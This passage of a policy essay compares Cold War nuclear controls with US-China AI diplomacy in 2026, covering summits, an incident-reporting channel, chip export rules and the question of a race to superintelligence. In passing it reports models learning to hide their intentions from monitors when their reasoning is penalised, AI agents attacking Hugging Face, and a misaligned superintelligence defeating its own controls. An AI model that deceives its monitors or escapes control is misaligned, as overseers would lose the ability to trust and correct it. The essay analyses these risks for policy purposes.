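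Rendall concludes that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nothing is done. That follows if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, but not if it keeps shrinking fast enough. If the risk were 10% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would never exceed about 19%. The permissive action links and the treaties may have lowered the yearly risk a little, but hardly anyone would claim that it has halved every decade.

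AI could become locked in for similar reasons, and perhaps faster, because voters use it directly to write code and answer letters, whereas they rarely notice the security that nuclear weapons provide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, so every climber has a reason to go up one more, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

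However, nuclear weapons stay dangerous for as long as they exist, while many people think superintelligence would pose a single period of danger that would end once somebody learned to align it. If they are right, a generation that took the risk would also live with the result, rather than leaving most of the burden to its descendants. Rendall doubts that the period would be so short. Alignment might be more like curing disease in general than curing polio, with new problems after every success. If so, the nuclear pattern of small risks and repeated postponement would fit AI rather well.

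### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears wanted governments to adopt what he called "existential security", a policy of protecting humanity as a whole instead of each nation separately. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that "a global security elite" would carry out this policy within the existing international hierarchy. Because humanity has no government, a few powerful states or experts would decide what threatens it and what other people must give up.

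They also object to treating risks as threats. An army on the border is a threat, and it ends if the army leaves. A risk is only a possible future harm, and people could justify endless precautions against it. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that the world might need constant surveillance of everyone to stop a single person from using a devastating invention.

The nuclear record gives some support to the complaint that international controls favour powerful countries. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation in 1946, thought that any international atomic authority would probably be American in practice. He had a point, since America and its allies dominated the United Nations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and asks all others to forgo nuclear weapons. The five promised to pursue disarmament but still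 have their weapons. A treaty that let China and the United States build advanced AI under supervision but barred India or Brazil from building it would invite the same complaint.

But a danger can be real even when the policy against it suits the powerful. A world with 30 nuclear powers would probably be more dangerous for Brazil too. Hobson and Corry raise good questions about who decides, but say much less about what a country without nuclear weapons should want instead.

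In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) wants the abolition of nuclear weapons and a new international order, but he thinks existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. He is more practical on this point than Sears, who saw thinking in national terms as the main obstacle. The locks support Lewis-Jones, because American national security was reason enough for US officials to want them on Soviet warheads.

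### Which AI safety methods could rivals share?

The reasoning behind the locks is the part of the nuclear record that applies best to AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for America's own sake. But it warns that help with safety must not also advance Chinese AI, and suggests it may be wiser to avoid technical matters and stick to subjects such as risk-management procedures and incident reports. The possible forms of help differ a good deal in how much they would advance Chinese AI.

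| What a country could share | How it might prevent a disaster | How it might strengthen the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, such as who may halt a training run | The rival stops a dangerous project sooner | Hardly at all |
| Reports of accidents | The rival avoids the same mistake | The report may show how to make a system work |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The rival notices the danger earlier | It could train its models on similar tasks |
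| Protection against theft | Criminals cannot steal a dangerous model | The giver's own spies find it harder to get in |
| Training methods that make AI do as it is told | A very capable system is less likely to escape control | The system becomes a better product and a better weapon |

Protecting an AI system from theft is the closest equivalent of putting a permissive action link on a nuclear weapon, since both prevent unauthorized use. Alignment methods are different because they change how the system itself behaves, which also makes it better at doing what its operator wants.

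Accident reports can help a rival, because a description of someone else's failure can save months of work. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project. Groves, the project's director, supported publication because he wanted to make clear what people could safely discuss, and he believed the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem in the reactors at Hanford, where America made its plutonium. Groves had the passage removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed what was missing.

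Warnings about what not to do may be safer to share. For example, OpenAI found that penalising a model for its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. A Chinese developer who knew this could avoid training a model to deceive its monitors, and would gain little else from the knowledge. OpenAI published the result, so anyone can already read it.

Helping a rival with safety can also backfire by making it bolder. As an invented example, suppose there is a 40% chance that a rival will build superintelligence and a 10% chance that it would lose control if it did, which makes a 4% chance of disaster. A new safety method halves the chance of losing control to 5%, but the added confidence raises the chance that the rival builds it to 90%. The chance of disaster rises from 4% to 4.5%. A method that worked much better would still be worth sharing. The locks carried less of this risk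 because the Soviet Union already had its weapons and meant to keep them.

RAND also points to the value of early contact between experts, since people who already know each other cooperate more easily when something urgent happens. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed the official work. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, experts from both countries still met there in July 2026. Such a channel is fragile and can't commit either government to anything, but it would be much harder to create during an emergency.

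### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments invented nuclear weapons and owned all of them, so two leaders could decide what happened to them, but companies own most advanced AI. Allison thinks this makes AI more different from nuclear weapons than similar to them, and he calls the idea that Washington might nationalise the leading companies "sheer fantasy" unless there is a major catastrophe. AI is also already used throughout the economy, whereas hardly anyone would have lost a job in 1946 if the world had stopped making plutonium.

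AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Photographs showed people what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas the argument that humans could lose control of superintelligence still depends on theory and much smaller incidents. Some people therefore hope for a warning shot, a disaster bad enough to convince governments but small enough to survive. The record of the 1940s is not encouraging. Hiroshima made international control a serious proposal, but it also showed how much power the bomb gave its owner, and Stalin launched his crash programme the same month. An AI disaster might likewise strengthen the case for international control while making rivals more eager to build the technology, especially if others thought they could control the system that caused it.

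Another difference is that more warheads add little once a country can destroy its enemy even after suffering a surprise attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful to a state. The superpowers could agree on limits partly because each already had plenty of warheads, but rivals in AI may never feel that they have enough.

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than the wartime allies had and were in less direct conflict. That should make cooperation easier, though relations between China and the United States have hardly improved since.

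The most important difference is that a nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody uses it. It has no goals, cannot copy itself, and will not look for a way around its lock. A fairly simple device could therefore prevent unauthorised use, and engineers could be confident that it worked. A lock for a misaligned superintelligence would have to hold against the system it was locking, which might be better at finding flaws than the lock's builders. One country could still share such a lock with another, but neither would have a safe way to test it.

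## Do the United States and China treat AI as a shared danger?

China and the United States both say that AI poses shared dangers, but they have acted on that view mainly where they had to give up little. By early December 2026, they had promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, opened talks on AI risks and agreed to warn each other about serious accidents. Neither had accepted any limit on its AI's capabilities, and each was still trying to get ahead of the other.

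### The promise about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently. At the two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva six months earlier, the Americans had complained about Chinese misuse of the technology and the Chinese about American restrictions.

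The Lima promise addresses a danger that the two countries share. If one country's AI system mistook a satellite launch for an attack and fired nuclear weapons in response, the other country would retaliate. But the promise was easy to make, since few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It included no inspections, and it left both countries free to build AI for other purposes.

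Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help it retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, and they think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also worry that people may rely too heavily on AI's judgement in a crisis. A president with ten minutes to decide could do whatever a computer recommended without breaking the Lima promise.

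### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the visit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether the two sides could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. They did not do so in May, when they agreed only to talk. The channel for reporting accidents came only in September.

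The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is the danger that Mundie and Friedman called a common foe. It is also the easiest one for two leading powers to agree on, because they give up almost nothing by keeping the best models away from everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty appealed to the superpowers for the same reason.

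In the same interview, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for America to keep its lead, and that this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. He was using relative power to explain an agreement about a common danger. The protocol may still be in preparation, but China did not include it in the short list of results it announced after the next summit.

### Washington, September 2026

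The first AI talks under the new arrangement took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they were held under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, alongside discussions of tariff cuts and investment. This is practical because the trade teams already meet regularly. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, and a warning about a dangerous AI system should not have to wait for a trade deal.

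After the summit, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue.

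The American name is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", has renamed the whole technology "super intelligence". The name is therefore not evidence that the two governments are discussing machines far more capable than people, or that either government now believes in the danger of losing control of them. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

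The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which could matter more than the AI dialogue if an AI failure looked like an attack. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts seemed to be an effort to make stability last. That seems fair, because relationships between officials may outlast the personal warmth between two presidents, which disappears when one of them leaves office.

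Xi and Trump differed on how to handle AI at home. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Prosecutors can punish a company that breaks the law, and the threat of prosecution may make other companies careful, but prosecutors could do little about a system that had already escaped human control.

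Xi also returned to the question he had put to Trump in May. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, reports that Xi declared at the White House arrival ceremony, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." He said that the rejuvenation of China and making America great again could go hand in hand. Wang takes him to mean that neither country need treat the other's success as a threat to its existence. This answers Allison's seesaw by denying that one side must go down when the other goes up. But Xi's reason did not involve a common danger, and it would apply equally if AI were harmless.

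### Who would answer an alert?

The channel for AI incidents is the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on, at least on paper. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. An alert could keep an accident from looking like sabotage and give the other country time to protect its networks, without making either side's AI stronger.

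Two days before the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither the channel's staff nor the procedure after an alert was public. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have had to tell Washington, whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing, or how serious the damage would have had to be to require either report.

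Governments can pass on only what companies tell them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, and that New York's law gives them about 72 hours. China's frameworks also require rapid reporting. But because the American laws are state laws, a report might first reach state officials who have no direct channel to Beijing. Even 72 hours is a long time for software. The Hugging Face attack lasted four and a half days, so a company that noticed it immediately but took the full 72 hours to report it would have done so when the attack was two-thirds over.

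A government might also stay silent about an escaped model because warning its rival would reveal that one of its laboratories had built a model capable of escaping. If the two countries were close to superintelligence, that might be its most valuable secret. The channel will therefore probably work better for moderate accidents than for those that would endanger every state.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

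Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced a new understanding about military AI, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. It goes beyond the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent's descriptions of it differed. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act alone in *major* military actions. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets without waiting for an order would break the first rule but probably not the second.

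It is also unclear whether both sides understand the promise in the same way. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, and Trump proposes closer cooperation on superintelligence, as well as on farm products and energy. The report does not mention military AI. Xi's words are broader and less definite than Bessent's. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

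The military understanding doesn't decide who builds the better model, but it could affect who wins a battle, even though Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition". People take time to make decisions, so an army that waits for its officers may lose to one that lets machines fire first. Each side would therefore need some confidence that the other was keeping its word, but no inspector can easily tell from outside whether a drone is waiting for a human order.

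Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports these restrictions and the leaders' agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI, which remain undefined. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved after the meeting. The United States thus promised to manage AI as a shared danger in the same week that it took a step that would slow only China.

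### America's wish to win

American AI policy usually starts from the goal of winning. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and described the country as being in a race for global dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", as well as Trump's more recent announcement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that America was leading China and everyone else.

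The Action Plan addressed safety. It recommended testing the most capable models for risks to national security, and funding research into how AI systems work and how people can control them. One reason it gave was that armed forces can hardly rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. This reason is sensible, but it belongs to a contest for relative power, because controllable AI makes an army stronger. A country could fund research on control to win that contest as easily as out of fear of a catastrophe.

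In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, the most capable ones. According to GCSP, it told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order concentrates on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. It is better evidence of concern than a speech, because a company that took part might have to delay a product by a month. But companies could refuse, and those under the most pressure to release quickly have the strongest reason to do so. A test before release would also have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack.

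At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He worried that precautions would slow America down, but he did not call the danger imaginary. Armstrong and colleagues' model describes this choice to put speed ahead of precautions.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese AI models that anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, an article in The Record, cites Airbnb and DoorDash as examples of American companies that have adopted these models because of their low cost. The chairs called this adoption a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

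The chairs recommended building more American downloadable models, which shows that they were mainly concerned about dependence on a rival. Building more of them would do little about a shared hazard and might increase it. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, it is hard to recall, so a criminal who removes its safeguards can keep using it whichever country it came from. If the chairs had been mainly worried about that, they might have wanted fewer powerful models of this kind.

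Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite approach. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, as Reason explained in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill fits the idea of a shared hazard better than any other American proposal because it treats the technology as dangerous even when Americans build it. It has not become law. An obvious objection is that an American statute cannot stop a Chinese laboratory. Few members of Congress would want to rely on China not trying to build superintelligence, but if it isn't, the objection is weaker.

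### China's drive to lead

In 2017 the Chinese government set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and since 2025 its "AI Plus" policy has pushed the technology into factories, hospitals and public services. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the second-tier American chips they could still buy because they were trying to build their own. These efforts would make China stronger and less dependent on the United States, as we would expect from Allison's account of a rising power.

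Chinese leaders have also warned about the danger for some time. Xi called for the prevention of AI risks in July 2026 and did so again at both autumn summits. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had been more explicit in its 2024 safety framework, which raised the possibility that AI could one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. This scenario is much closer to what worries critics of the Thucydides Trap than anything in the two governments' joint announcements.

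Some Chinese institutions have turned such warnings into procedures. GCSP reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the safety organisation Concordia, requires models to be tested for extreme risks before release, and that TC260's standards take a similar approach. TC260 also puts systems trained with about 10²⁶ or more calculations in a special tier. A draft American bill and a South Korean law use a similar threshold. This similarity is useful because a treaty on dangerous AI would need a common definition of the systems it covers. But a laboratory's rules bind only the laboratories that adopt them, and systems below a threshold based on computing power will become more capable as algorithms improve.

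The Chinese phrase "under human control" is also ambiguous. A government that already regulates what chatbots may tell its citizens has good reason to want AI that obeys, whether or not it fears extinction. The same test might check both that a model won't help someone make a virus and that it won't discuss a banned subject. Chinese safety rules are therefore evidence of concern about AI, but weaker evidence that China sees AI as a danger to every state.

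GCSP is more optimistic. It argues that the major powers are starting to agree on four catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It admits that the last is the most debated and the hardest to define. The governments therefore seem to agree least about loss of control, which is the clearest shared hazard of the four and the only one that would give both of them a selfish reason to stop.

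### Who is racing to superintelligence?

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds that the story of a race to superintelligence comes mostly from American actors. Rendall and colleagues, who cite his recent work with three co-authors, also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". As American examples of this story, they cite Trump, the congressional commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whom they quote on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

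The finding matters because the fear of a Chinese project is the main reason for an American one. In the simple model used earlier, a government should build superintelligence only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do so. If China mainly wants better factories, the likelihood that it will build superintelligence might be below that threshold. American companies also have an interest in making that likelihood seem higher, because a national race is a good argument against regulating them.

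There is also evidence of Chinese interest in superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, named superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal, and the founder of DeepSeek has long said that he wants to build AGI. These are companies, not the Chinese state, but private firms are also the ones building AI in America. A policy of spreading AI through the economy would also produce many of the things that a race to superintelligence needs, such as chips, power stations and engineers. China could then switch to pursuing superintelligence much faster than if it had to start from nothing.

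A country's silence is poor evidence of restraint. Stalin did not announce his crash atomic bomb programme in August 1945, and a country that is behind has good reason not to advertise a race it might lose. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about who tells the story of an AI race. That makes it unlikely that China had committed to an all-out race by 2026, but it is much weaker evidence of what China would do if it thought America was close to winning.

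The American account of an AI race could also become self-fulfilling. If officials in Beijing hear every week that the winner of AI wins everything, and then lose access to another kind of chip, they may conclude that they need superintelligence too. A Chinese reader would take Bessent's remark that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models as a warning, and would see an American programme that began purely as a precaution the same way.

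### Safety talk as a weapon

Each government suspects that the other is using the shared danger to gain an advantage. In May, Bessent told Americans that Beijing wanted to talk because America was ahead. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected further American controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced, which came with the November chip rules.

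The Chinese suspicion is reasonable, because a pause helps whichever country is ahead when it starts. Germany distrusted Churchill's proposed naval holiday for the same reason. America leads in chips, so if it proposed a joint limit on the computing power used to train AI and China agreed, China might never catch up. The export controls deepen the suspicion that Cai described, because American officials defend them partly on security grounds.

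American officials have their own reasons for distrust. The 2025 Action Plan warned that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and called for countering Chinese influence in the bodies that govern AI. On this view, a Chinese proposal for global rules is a way to weaken America's advantages and win support from countries with few chips of their own. The partnerships with 28 countries are consistent with this view, although poorer countries may simply want the technology.

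A government that truly feared superintelligence would still rather have the other country make the sacrifices, so its warnings can be both sincere and self-serving. Asking which country a measure would burden is therefore more useful than guessing at the motives of those who propose it. The wish for advantage is a poor explanation when a government restrains its own laboratories and its rival shares the benefit, but a measure that burdens only the rival can be explained without any fear of a common danger.

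| Action | Who bears most of the cost | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Both countries, but very little | Shared hazard |
| Channel for AI incidents | Whichever country has to admit an accident | Shared hazard |
| Protocol against misuse by terrorists and criminals | Groups outside both governments | Both |
| American tests before release | American companies that volunteer | Both |
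| Chinese tests before release | Chinese laboratories | Both |
| American limits on chip exports | China, and American chip makers | Relative power |
| Chinese programme to replace American chips | China | Relative power |
| Limits on Chinese models in America | Chinese developers and their American customers | Relative power |
| Proposed ban on superintelligence | American companies | Shared hazard |

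China pays for its own chip programme but expects to keep the benefits, so the programme is consistent with a contest for relative power. The American chip controls are harder to classify. They might delay a Chinese accident, and someone who thinks America is the more careful country could defend them as a way to keep a dangerous technology out of careless hands. But the administration wants American laboratories, which are closer to building superintelligence, to go faster, and one would expect it to place some comparable restraint on them if the danger were the main reason for the controls.

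The measures that best fit a shared hazard either require little of either government or are not yet law. This may be because the two governments do not really believe in the danger, or because they believe in it but don't trust each other, as in a trust dilemma. Their conduct towards each other looks much the same in both cases.

The two governments' conduct at home is more informative, because some precautions don't depend on trusting a rival. Washington could require companies to secure their test environments and report escapes to the federal government, and American laboratories would lose very little ground to China by complying. Instead, it has chosen a voluntary scheme aimed mainly at cyberattacks. Distrust of China doesn't explain that choice well, so doubt about the danger or dislike of regulation probably plays a large part. Beijing asks more of its developers, but partly to control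 what its citizens read. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne reports that the planned tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce appear to depend on that meeting.
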